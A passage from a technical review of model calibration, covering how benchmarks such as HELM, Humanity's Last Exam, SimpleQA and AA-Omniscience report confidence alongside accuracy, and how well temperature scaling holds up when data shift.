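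They also tried penalties of 3 and 9 points. Without the method, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The models answered too often even though they were given the penalty for a mistake. This may be the paper's most useful result for deciding what to report, because it shows overconfidence in commercial models on a task where accuracy would not have revealed it.

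### Replies to the guessing argument

A model gets the same mark whether it attaches 30% or 99% confidence to an answer, so accuracy does not reward overconfidence directly. Right-or-wrong grading does penalize withholding an answer. The argument therefore shows that benchmarks should stop treating abstention as failure, but it does not by itself show that they should publish a calibration error. A benchmark could meet the objection by adding a penalty for wrong answers, without reporting calibration.

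Kalai and colleagues doubt that calibration error is a good measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. One that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would never hallucinate but would have a calibration error of 100%. The first example is similar to Ferrer and Ramos's complaint that a calibrated system can be useless. Both examples show that calibration error should be reported alongside accuracy, not that it should be left out.

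Their theory implies that a well-calibrated pretrained model must make errors, which can also look like an argument against calibration. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration here refers to the probabilities a model assigns to whole pieces of text, and roughly means that the model produces plausible statements as often as they appear in the training data. A chatbot that declines to give uncertain birthdays departs from those frequencies, but it can still be well calibrated in the confidence it gives for its answers, which is what matters to a user.

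Stated penalties have practical weaknesses too. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests that state one are less like ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on the setting, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. And a model can do well on a penalized score by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model which declined all 6,000 of their questions would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, although no model attempted fewer than 42%.

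The claim about incentives has the least evidence. The SimpleQA experiment shows which method a score would favour, but it doesn't show that any developer rejected a method for that reason. GPT-5-mini is an awkward example for the argument because OpenAI released it even though it abstained far more than o4-mini and was less accurate on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and that decline happened while leaderboards mainly ranked models by accuracy.

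Developers can also reward abstention in training without waiting for benchmarks to change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This could suggest that benchmarks don't matter much, though Kalai and colleagues would probably reply that such methods already exist and that accuracy rankings discourage developers from using them.

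*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats and endorses the guessing argument and names many of the same benchmarks. This shows that the argument has spread, but the paper does not test how developers respond.

### What benchmarks have published

Research introducing benchmarks has reported calibration more often than the resulting leaderboards have. Several teams measured it when they introduced a benchmark, but the rankings people later quoted didn't include it.

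| Benchmark | Confidence measure in the original | Rescaling | Usual headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge (from 2010) | None | None | Error rate |
| GLUE (2018) | None | None | Average task score |
| MMLU (2020) | Confidence against accuracy, by subject | None | Accuracy |
| BIG-bench (2022) | Brier score and calibration error | None | Accuracy on a subset of tasks |
| HELM (2022) | ECE | Reported before and after Platt scaling | Task scores |
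| SimpleQA (2024) | Stated confidence against accuracy | None | Accuracy |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Calibration error from stated confidence | None | Accuracy, often with calibration error |
| AA-Omniscience (2025) | None, but wrong answers cost points | Not applicable | Omniscience Index |

ImageNet and GLUE were the leading public contests for image classifiers and language models in their day. Entrants submitted only their predicted answers, which the organizers compared with the correct ones. The organizers could not calculate calibration error because they did not have the probabilities behind those answers. Knowledge of the calibration of ImageNet classifiers comes from separate research, such as the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

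MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the paper that introduced it, Hendrycks and colleagues plotted GPT-3's average confidence, based on the model's uncorrected probabilities, against its accuracy in each subject. They found gaps of up to 24 percentage points when the model saw no worked examples first. Later users of the test mostly reported a single accuracy figure, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, also uses accuracy as its main score.

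BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks by several hundred contributors, reported as one of its main findings that calibration improved as models grew larger but remained poor. BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 of these tasks, became the most widely used part. It was limited to tasks with multiple-choice or exact-match grading, which are easy to score as right or wrong. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of freely downloadable models until updates stopped in 2025, averaged BIG-Bench Hard scores with those from five other benchmarks.

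### HELM before and after

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project, went furthest towards what advocates of reporting want. Its 2022 version measured calibration alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It calculated ECE for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and its metrics include the error that remains after Platt scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but fits two parameters instead of one. Readers could see how badly calibrated a model was as released and how much of the error a simple correction removed. But ECE requires the model's probabilities, so HELM had no sound way to calculate it for models whose owners withheld them.

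The project's main leaderboard later became much narrower. Kalai and colleagues examined the June 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, which covered 22 models and five tests. Four tests mark each answer or instruction as pass or fail, and the fifth is WildBench. None of the five main scores measures calibration. They note that HELM as a whole still contains hundreds of evaluations, which the project condenses into small leaderboards because of "limits on cost and attention".

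### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept calibration in its main results table. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe its 2,500 questions, which came from nearly 1,000 specialists, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each model has to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The organizers compare the unadjusted percentages with accuracy. They use root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does and is never lower than ECE on the same bins.

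| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

The paper appeared in January 2026, but all these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the current frontier. They do show why calibration error is worth reporting alongside accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are less than four points apart in accuracy but 22 points apart in calibration error. On hard academic questions, GPT-5's stated confidence was still a poor guide to whether it was right, but a much better one than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

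The way the questions were chosen makes the errors look larger than they would be on an ordinary test. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organizers rejected questions that the models could answer. A perfectly calibrated model that is 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions should get 800 right. If the organizers keep only the 200 it gets wrong, its accuracy on them is zero and its calibration error is 80%. The effect is weaker, but still present, for a model that wasn't used in the selection, because different models make partly different mistakes. The table therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence is typically 70 or 80 points too high.

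Temperature scaling alone could not correct errors this large. A stated confidence concerns two outcomes, right and wrong, so raising the temperature can lower a confidence of 90% towards 50% but not below it. If the model is right only 5% of the time when it states 90%, the correction also needs an offset, as in Platt scaling.

The benchmark also offers a weak test of whether developers improve what is scored. Its results report calibration error alongside accuracy, and GPT-5 did far better on calibration than earlier models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate than DeepSeek R1 and had almost the same calibration error, and the figures don't show that publishing the scores caused either result.

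### SimpleQA and Omniscience in 2026

OpenAI's SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its paper also compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy, a procedure that Humanity's Last Exam borrowed. Kalai and colleagues note that people often report plain accuracy as the main SimpleQA result, contrary to its designers' intent. On that measure, the February 2026 runs gave Gemini 3 Pro 71%, GPT-5 and Grok 4 49% each, and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. With a one-point penalty for mistakes and no scoring rule stated in the question, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost level at 0.05, 0.02 and 0.07, and Claude Opus 4.5 moves from last place to second.

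Omniscience includes the penalty for wrong answers in its headline score and instructs models to answer only if they are confident. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile whenever a model's chance of being right is above 50%, but a model could take "confident" to mean 60% or 95%. The index therefore partly measures how a model interprets the instruction. When Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025, only three models scored above zero.

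According to a second-hand report on the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record accuracy of 57% on the benchmark with a hallucination rate of 86%. Those figures would mean about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and an index of about 20, well above the best score at launch. But the hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5's 81%. The index rose because the model answered more questions correctly, even though it gave wrong answers to a slightly larger share of the rest. The site's description of the model as wrong nearly nine times out of ten beyond the limits of its training is easy to misread, because the 86% excludes every question the model got right. About 60% of the answers it gave were correct.

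Developers have also begun to publish such scores. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

### Why calibration was left out

A belief among researchers that temperature scaling had solved calibration would not explain the missing figures well. The ImageNet challenge was already ranking classifiers by error rate seven years before Guo and colleagues published their paper, and MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM all measured calibration after it. The belief also would not explain why the figures are missing for a benchmark such as SWE-bench, which scores software patches by whether they pass tests. A patch has no fixed list of options whose logits an engineer could rescale to get the probability that it works.

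Missing probabilities better explain why some benchmarks don't report calibration. Entrants in the early contests sent only answers, and HELM's approach would have become harder to maintain as more companies withheld probabilities. But an organizer can ask a language model to state its confidence, as Humanity's Last Exam does, so missing probabilities can't explain every omission after 2024.

The cost of measuring calibration depends on the method. Asking for a percentage adds a few words to each answer, while testing a model at several penalties requires rerunning the whole benchmark for each one. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues on four models cost $2,778.56, mainly because the models reasoned at length. That is a small expense for a large laboratory, but the total would be large for a volunteer leaderboard with hundreds of entries.

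Disagreement about the metric probably mattered too. HELM used ECE, BIG-bench used both ECE and the Brier score, Humanity's Last Exam used an RMS error, and Omniscience used a penalty for wrong answers, so readers can't compare a model's results across the four. Accuracy is the obvious choice for an organizer who wants a column that readers will recognize.

The appeal of a single accuracy number best explains why calibration was in the original MMLU, BIG-bench and SimpleQA papers but disappeared from the rankings built on them, even though the data and methods for measuring it were already available. It also fits the remark by Kalai and colleagues about cost and attention, and OpenAI's description of how people average accuracy over dozens of tests. Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain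 traction", so having a suitable measure was evidently not enough to get it adopted.

All of this is inferred from what organizers published. Leaderboards seldom explain why a metric was left out, and there is no direct evidence of the organizers' motives. Some may have dropped calibration because they thought users could easily correct it, but confirming that would require finding statements from the time or asking them. Until then, the claim that temperature scaling caused the neglect is a guess, and the earlier contests show that it cannot be the whole explanation.

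## Does a fitted temperature hold when the data change?

Leaving calibration to a benchmark's users assumes that they can fit a temperature on one set of examples and rely on it for others. The 2017 experiments did not test this on changed data. Data often change after an engineer has fitted T, for example when a company starts selling in another country. Calibration then depends on whether the model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

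### The same logits with lower accuracy

In the earlier example with logits of 4, 1 and 0, T = 2 leaves confidence 0.24 too high if accuracy falls from 74% to 50% while the logits stay the same. The table compares that gap with the gaps at other temperatures:

| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Gap on the old data (74% right) | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
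| Gap on the new data (50% right) | +0.44 | +0.24 | 0.00 |

Correcting the new gap would require raising T from 2 to about 5. Dividing the logits by 5 gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0, whose exponentials are 2.23, 1.22 and 1.00, so the first option gets a probability of about half. An engineer couldn't tell from the model's outputs that T needed to change, because the outputs are the same as before. The engineer would need labels for the new examples to see that accuracy had fallen.

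An outdated temperature can still be better than none. On the new data, the gap is 0.24 at T = 2, compared with 0.44 with no correction. Because the model was already overconfident and became more overconfident on the new data, lowering its confidence by 0.20 helps in both cases.

Real models usually become less confident on unfamiliar data, so their logits don't stay fixed as they do here. The models would stay calibrated if their confidence fell exactly as much as their accuracy, but in most experiments confidence falls less.

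### Corrupted images and scrambled advertising data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network when the data change. These included the uncorrected network, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, dropout (averaging many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off) and approximate Bayesian methods. For temperature scaling, they fitted T on ordinary validation data and did not change it afterwards.

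They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures altered by 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity, which gave 80 altered versions of each dataset. They also tested models that predict whether a user will click on an ad, using 37 million records from Criteo, and simulated change by replacing some of the category codes in each record with random ones. The table gives ECE across all the altered versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

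| Data | ECE across versions | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
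| Criteo | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling usually still helped on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, it cut the median ECE by more than half. But for a quarter of the corruptions, confidence and accuracy differed by more than 18 percentage points on average after scaling. That is worse than the 16.53% that Guo and colleagues measured for a network without scaling on clean CIFAR-100 images.

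The ImageNet results are much like the worked example. Scaling lowered the lower quartile of calibration error by 0.026, the median by 0.030 and the upper quartile by 0.035. These reductions are similar in size, but they removed nearly half of the error at the lower quartile and only a fifth at the upper quartile.

On the Criteo data, temperature scaling made the predicted probabilities worse. Median ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.113, and the median Brier score and log loss also rose. A company that fitted T on last month's clicks could therefore end up with worse probabilities than if it had left them unscaled. Ensembles didn't improve the median ECE on these data either, although they had a better Brier score than the unscaled network.

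For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from ten newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others. None of its labels could be right for those posts, so they checked whether the model became less confident. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase its uncertainty on the unfamiliar posts. Only the ensembles were consistently more uncertain about them.

Ensembles did best on most measures, but an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computing to train and run as a single network. The first five networks provided most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption than the original, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage.

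These results contradict the premise that a fitted temperature remains right once the model is in use. Fitting one can still help, since an image classifier with an outdated T was usually better calibrated than one with no correction. The results date from 2019 and cover one or two network designs per dataset, and most of the changes to the data were artificial.

### Newer networks and stable rankings

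In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) report more hopeful results. They measured 180 image models from 16 families, including newer designs such as the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They fitted each model's temperature on 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Then they tested the models on other photographs from the same set, corrupted versions, a newly collected test set, drawings and other art, and photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong.

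As in the 2019 study, calibration got worse as the images became more corrupted, but more slowly for ViT and another new design, MLP-Mixer. This was true before and after scaling. The models that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs also tended to be best calibrated on the altered ones. If no other model beat a model on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, none did on the naturally shifted sets either.

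This result is compatible with that of Ovadia and colleagues because the two studies compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues kept the network the same and changed how it produced probabilities, and the method that looked best on ordinary data was often not the best on altered data. Minderer and colleagues compared different networks, and the order on ordinary data mostly held on altered data. A benchmark usually compares networks, so the second result is more relevant to its rankings. It suggests that a calibration figure from ordinary test data can help a user choose a model for conditions the benchmark did not test.

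After temperature scaling on ordinary photographs, calibration error still grew with corruption in every model family. The stable rankings mean only that the models kept roughly the same order as their errors grew, and they do not suggest that the correction still works on corrupted images.

The study also tests the premise that models no longer differ importantly in calibration once each has its own temperature. Model families still differed, and more clearly than before. ViT, MLP-Mixer and a large ResNet family called BiT overlapped before scaling but separated afterwards, with ViT better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy. Changing the amount of pretraining data (the images a network learns from before engineers adapt it to a task) did not remove the gap. One BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 after scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

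People who would omit calibration could cite one part of the paper. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can decline a model's least confident predictions at a fixed cost, as a clinic might by sending doubtful scans to a doctor. They compared a large BiT model with a small one. The large model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the small model's ECE was 0.009 lower. The large model cost less to use unless the user declined more than about 70% of cases. The more accurate model also cost less in most comparisons between other pairs, including one in which one model was 3 percentage points better on accuracy and the other was 3 points better on calibration.

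That comparison is weaker evidence against the importance of calibration than it looks. It fixes the share of cases the user declines, so the result depends on which predictions are least confident, not on how high the confidences are. If every confidence were 20 points too high, the user would decline the same cases and get the same result. But with the same error, a clinic that refers every scan below 90% confidence would refer too few scans.

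### When a model starts out underconfident

In the example at the start of this section, T lowers the confidence of an overconfident model, but some newer image models are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) studied six networks on ImageNet in *Beyond Overconfidence* and found that the three newest designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were right more often than their confidence implied.

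On ordinary photographs, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and that of an older ViT from 0.038 to 0.021. ConvNeXt, the more accurate model, was therefore worse calibrated than ViT before scaling but better calibrated afterward. This is another case of the reversal that defenders of the careful form warn about.

Without temperature scaling, the newer models became better calibrated as the corruption of the photographs got worse. They had been underconfident, and their accuracy fell more than their confidence, which brought the two closer together. Scaling had already corrected the underconfidence, so the same change pushed the scaled models toward overconfidence. At the two highest levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with scaling than without it.

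Suppose a yes-or-no model is 70% confident and right 80% of the time. A temperature of about 0.61 raises its confidence to 80%. If accuracy on new data then drops to 70% and the logits stay the same, the uncorrected model is perfectly calibrated and the corrected one is 10 points too confident. If accuracy drops to 60%, the uncorrected model is 10 points too confident and the corrected one is 20 points too confident. Fitting T below 1 removed the underconfidence that would have offset some or all of the drop in accuracy.

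The same mechanism could explain why scaling also increased the error on the advertising data, though that is a guess about the temperature that Ovadia and colleagues fitted.

Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of models trained with label smoothing. They point out that such a model is badly calibrated on ordinary data and looks good only at the level of corruption that happens to cancel its bias. The pattern is therefore not a reason to leave models underconfident. They also trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the images were. After scaling, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. An evaluator who looked only at raw confidence on corrupted images would have preferred the wrong training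 method.

Hekler and colleagues also used two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older ResNet misclassified. The effect of scaling depended on both the model and the set. It helped the older ResNet and ViT on both sets. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but hurt it on ImageNet-A, and it hurt EVA even on ImageNet-V2. So knowing only that scaling helps on ImageNet isn't enough to predict whether it will help one of these models on a slightly different set of photographs.

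The harm was modest, however. Even when scaling made calibration worse, the newer models still had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones. More flexible corrections were not safer. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve from confidence to accuracy, beat temperature scaling on ordinary photographs, but its advantage narrowed under heavy corruption. For ViT at the highest level of corruption, temperature scaling did better.

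The newer models' resistance to corruption also disappeared on photographs of skin lesions. Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and ResNet to classify these photographs and then corrupted the test images. Every network's calibration error rose along with its error rate. The researchers think the earlier resistance came from pretraining on huge numbers of photographs similar to the test images, which is seldom possible for medical images.

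### New scanners, hospitals and cameras

Experimenters can easily control the strength of artificial blur, but deployed models face other kinds of change. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic changes. They tested mammogram classifiers on images from other scanners, tissue classifiers on slides from hospitals with different staining, and wildlife classifiers on photographs from cameras in new places.

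Their results partly support the idea that training methods look alike after correction. They compared ordinary training with label smoothing, focal loss and two other methods meant to improve calibration. Without a correction, combining label smoothing with a penalty on overconfident predictions usually did best on the changed data. After they fitted a correction, no method consistently beat ordinary training, which agrees with what Bohdal and colleagues found on unchanged data.

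Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated on changed data than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. Ensembles were also better calibrated than single models. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature to each member before averaging, because fitting one temperature to the average gave lower errors on the original data but higher errors on the changed data.

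The same trade-off appeared on five of the eight tasks, where methods that improved calibration on the changed data tended to make it worse on the original data. A developer who can choose only one temperature has to decide which data matter more, and a benchmark that tests only the original distribution will give a better score to a temperature chosen for that distribution.

### Satellite images under cloud

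In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied models that analyse satellite and aerial images. They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained networks, leaving the networks' weights unchanged. They fitted T once, on 400 clear images per dataset, because users would not normally have labelled examples of future bad weather. Then they added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur.

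Accuracy, averaged over the 16 networks and four datasets, fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud (level three of five) and 15% under the heaviest. Uncorrected ECE rose from roughly 0.04 to between 0.32 and 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, and nearly all the networks were overconfident.

They report that temperature scaling could not counteract this. With so little miscalibration on the clear images, the best temperature was probably close to 1, which would explain the result, since such a temperature changes almost nothing under cloud. Ensembles did not solve the problem either, although they had worked well in the 2019 experiments. Here each ensemble consisted of five small classifiers on top of the same unchanged network, so its members' predictions could differ much less. A third method, which replaced the small classifier with a Gaussian process (a model that represents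 uncertainty about the function it has learned), roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

Rankings held up less well in this study than in the one by Minderer and colleagues. Lehmann and colleagues compared the order of the networks on clear and cloudy images using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two orders are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated. Between clear images and moderate cloud, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE. The calibration ranking on clear images was therefore almost useless for predicting the ranking under moderate cloud.

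Two things may explain the disagreement. First, the 16 networks were nearly level on clear images, so small and partly accidental differences decided their order, while the 180 models in the earlier study covered a much wider range. Second, the simulated weather was severe enough to destroy most of the information in the images. With only 16 networks, any single value of τ is imprecise, but the order broke down under all three kinds of corruption.

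Networks with similar calibration error on clear images can differ widely under cloud. On the two datasets where every network received ordinary colour images, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.023, and those pretrained on everyday photographs had 0.024. Under moderate cloud, the averages were 0.44 and 0.25, so the clear-image figures would not help a buyer choose between the two groups for a cloudy region. Model developers in this field publish neither kind of figure. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on such models and found no calibration metric in any of them.

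### Language models that grade answers

Researchers often use one language model to judge whether another model's answer is correct, and the judge can give its verdict as a probability. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted to such a judge on one task works on another. They used 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. This gave 1,176 transfers, each with one judge, one task for fitting and another for testing.

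The judges' raw probabilities were poor. On the new task, the eight small open models in the main experiment had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

Afrin and Shihab measured how often a correction did harm. Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, had a harm rate of 0.34 when fitted on another task. Temperature scaling, which fits one, had a harm rate of 0.09 when fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task. The second correction was much safer, but the method and the source of the labels both changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

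Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a drop in accuracy could warn users that a correction had failed. It would have in the example at the start of this section, but in general it can mislead, because confidence may fall along with accuracy and leave calibration intact. They prove that two new tasks can have the same drop in accuracy and the same distribution of scores, yet the old correction is perfectly calibrated on one and wrong by 50 percentage points on the other. In their main experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and calibration failure was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. It fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

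The harm rates are rough because the experiments used only 24 examples to fit each correction and 24 to test it. The rates also may not apply to stronger judges, since all but one of the judges tested had 9 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than leading commercial models have.

### What each remedy requires

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a correction more reliable when the data change. How practical each one is depends mainly on the data needed to fit it.

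| Remedy | Labelled examples needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated images to the calibration set | Original data | A few unlabelled images of anything else |
| Distort the calibration images | Original data | A good guess at the changes to come |
| Learn a temperature for each domain | Several domains | Domains that resemble the future data |
| Adapt T to each input | Original data | Access to the network's internal layers |
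| Reweight the original examples | Original data | Unlabelled new data, and a stable link between inputs and answers |
| Refit T | New data | None |

Adding unrelated images to the calibration set takes the least effort and works surprisingly well. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the images already in the set. They labeled each one with equal probability for every class, since none of the classes is correct. A model can match such a label only by being less confident, so these images raise the fitted temperature. Adding ten of them, with the same logits, to the 100 predictions in the worked example would raise T from 2.0 to about 2.2 and lower confidence from 74% to about 70%. The model would then be slightly underconfident on the original data, but its confidence would be closer to its accuracy on data where accuracy is lower.

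For single models, this gave the best calibration on changed data in all eight tasks, even though the textures had nothing to do with mammograms or wildlife. It often made calibration worse on the original data, as the example suggests, and it also made calibration worse for ensembles. Using it amounts to guessing that accuracy will fall, without knowing how far.

Fitting the correction on randomly distorted calibration images is a more specific guess of the same kind, and it works to the extent that the distortions resemble the changes in later images. Fitting temperatures on several domains replaces the guess with real examples. A company with labelled scans from ten hospitals might learn how the best temperature varies between them and use that to predict it for an eleventh. Roschewitz and colleagues call the data requirement "highly impractical", because the method needs labelled examples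 from several domains and the new domain has to resemble them.

Other methods adapt the temperature to each input. Density-aware calibration measures how far an input lies from familiar examples inside the network and lowers confidence when the distance is large. This addresses the main weakness of a single T, which stays the same when the data become unfamiliar. In the experiments on realistic changes, however, it helped substantially with mammograms, made little difference on several tasks and did harm in some combinations. Another adaptive method, designed for changed data, was no better than ordinary temperature scaling once both had the unrelated texture images. The extra data seem to have mattered more than the complicated formula.

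Reweighting uses unlabelled examples from the new data. If night-time photographs are three times as common in the new data as in the original, an engineer can count each night-time photograph in the calibration set three times when fitting T. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights recover the loss that the correction would have on the new data if the original data include every kind of input found in the new data and the chance of each answer for a given input has not changed. In practice, the engineer has to estimate the weights. When Afrin and Shihab estimated them from the wording of the questions, reweighting worked in artificial tests but not when they moved between real tasks.

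Without some such assumption, no correction based on unlabelled data is guaranteed to restore calibration. Suppose the inputs and the model's outputs are the same at two clinics, but the model is always right at the first and right half the time at the second. A correction that uses only inputs and outputs has to give the same confidence at both. A confidence of 75% is off by 25 points at each clinic, and any other value is off by more at one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that any procedure without labels from the new data has a calibration error of at least 25 points in one of two indistinguishable cases.

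Refitting T on labels from the new data avoids the problem, and the result with 16 labels suggests that a few labels can be enough. But a sample of 16 is unreliable. If the true accuracy is 74%, an estimate from 16 examples has a standard error of 11 percentage points. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, there is a 19% chance that a random sample of 16 contains no mistakes, in which case fitting T pushes every confidence to 100%. Accurate models need more labels because their mistakes are rare. The engineer also has to notice when the data have changed and collect new labels each time.

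## What a single temperature leaves uncorrected

Even if the data never change and the fitted temperature stays right, one number can't remove every error. Scaling moves every confidence in the same direction, so it can't correct a model that is too confident in some cases and not confident enough in others. It also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When people disagree about an answer and the labels don't record that disagreement, the temperature is fitted to the wrong target.

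### Errors that cancel

A yes-or-no classifier might be 80% confident in every answer but right on 90% of adults' scans and 70% of children's. If each group makes up half of the cases, overall accuracy is 80%, the same as the classifier's confidence. ECE is then zero, because all the predictions fall into one bin, where the 10-point underconfidence on adults cancels the 10-point overconfidence on children.

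No temperature can give the two groups different confidences, because every scan has the same difference between its two logits and all logits are divided by the same T. Log loss over the whole calibration set is lowest when the shared confidence is 80%, so an engineer would find T = 1 and conclude that the model needs no correction. Raising the confidence to 90% would match the model's accuracy on the adults but make it 20 points too confident about the children.

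If the engineer knew which scans were adults' and which were children's, two temperatures would solve the problem. A T of about 0.63 would raise the model's confidence on the adults' scans to 90%, and a T of about 1.64 would lower it on the children's to 70%. Average log loss would fall from 0.50 to 0.47. Scores that separate calibration from refinement count this extra loss as refinement error, because the model gives the same output to cases with different success rates.

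Errors can cancel between classes in the same way. A model might be overconfident when it picks "benign" and underconfident when it picks "malignant", yet have a low ECE because ECE pools all picks with similar confidence. This was probably a small problem on CIFAR-100, where vector scaling gave every class nearly the same multiplier. But that result doesn't cover groups that span several classes, such as patients in one age range.

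Errors also vary with confidence. If a yes-or-no model is right 80% of the time when it is 90% confident, and 70% of the time when it is 60% confident, the first group needs a T of about 1.6 and the second about 0.5. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) plotted how much each prediction contributed to the calibration error of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The contributions differed widely, and the network was overconfident on a small but not negligible number of pictures. But they estimated the accuracy of each prediction from all the others in its confidence bin, so their plot can't reveal groups like the adults and children.

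Calibration that holds within many subgroups at once is called multicalibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a way to check for it, based on a result by Gollakota and colleagues, that needs labelled cases but no predefined list of groups. An evaluator trains a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence must be off for some group of cases. In the example, a second model that could recognize children's scans would predict error rates of 10% and 30%, while the classifier's confidence implies 20% for every scan.

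### Which predictions a person should check

A hospital might ask a doctor to review the fifth of scans on which a classifier is least confident. Because the share is fixed, only the order of the confidences matters. With two classes, the confidence in the top answer is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}},$$

where Δ is the difference between the two logits. A larger Δ gives a higher confidence at every T, so the doctor gets exactly the same scans with or without scaling. Scaling changes the referrals only if the hospital uses a fixed confidence cutoff instead.

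With three or more classes, the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

| Input | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

For the first input, two classes are somewhat less probable than the top class, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both. For the second, one class is already almost as probable as the top class, so it has little left to gain, and only the far less probable third class rises much. The top class therefore loses more probability on the first input, and above a temperature of about 1.7 the first prediction is less confident than the second.

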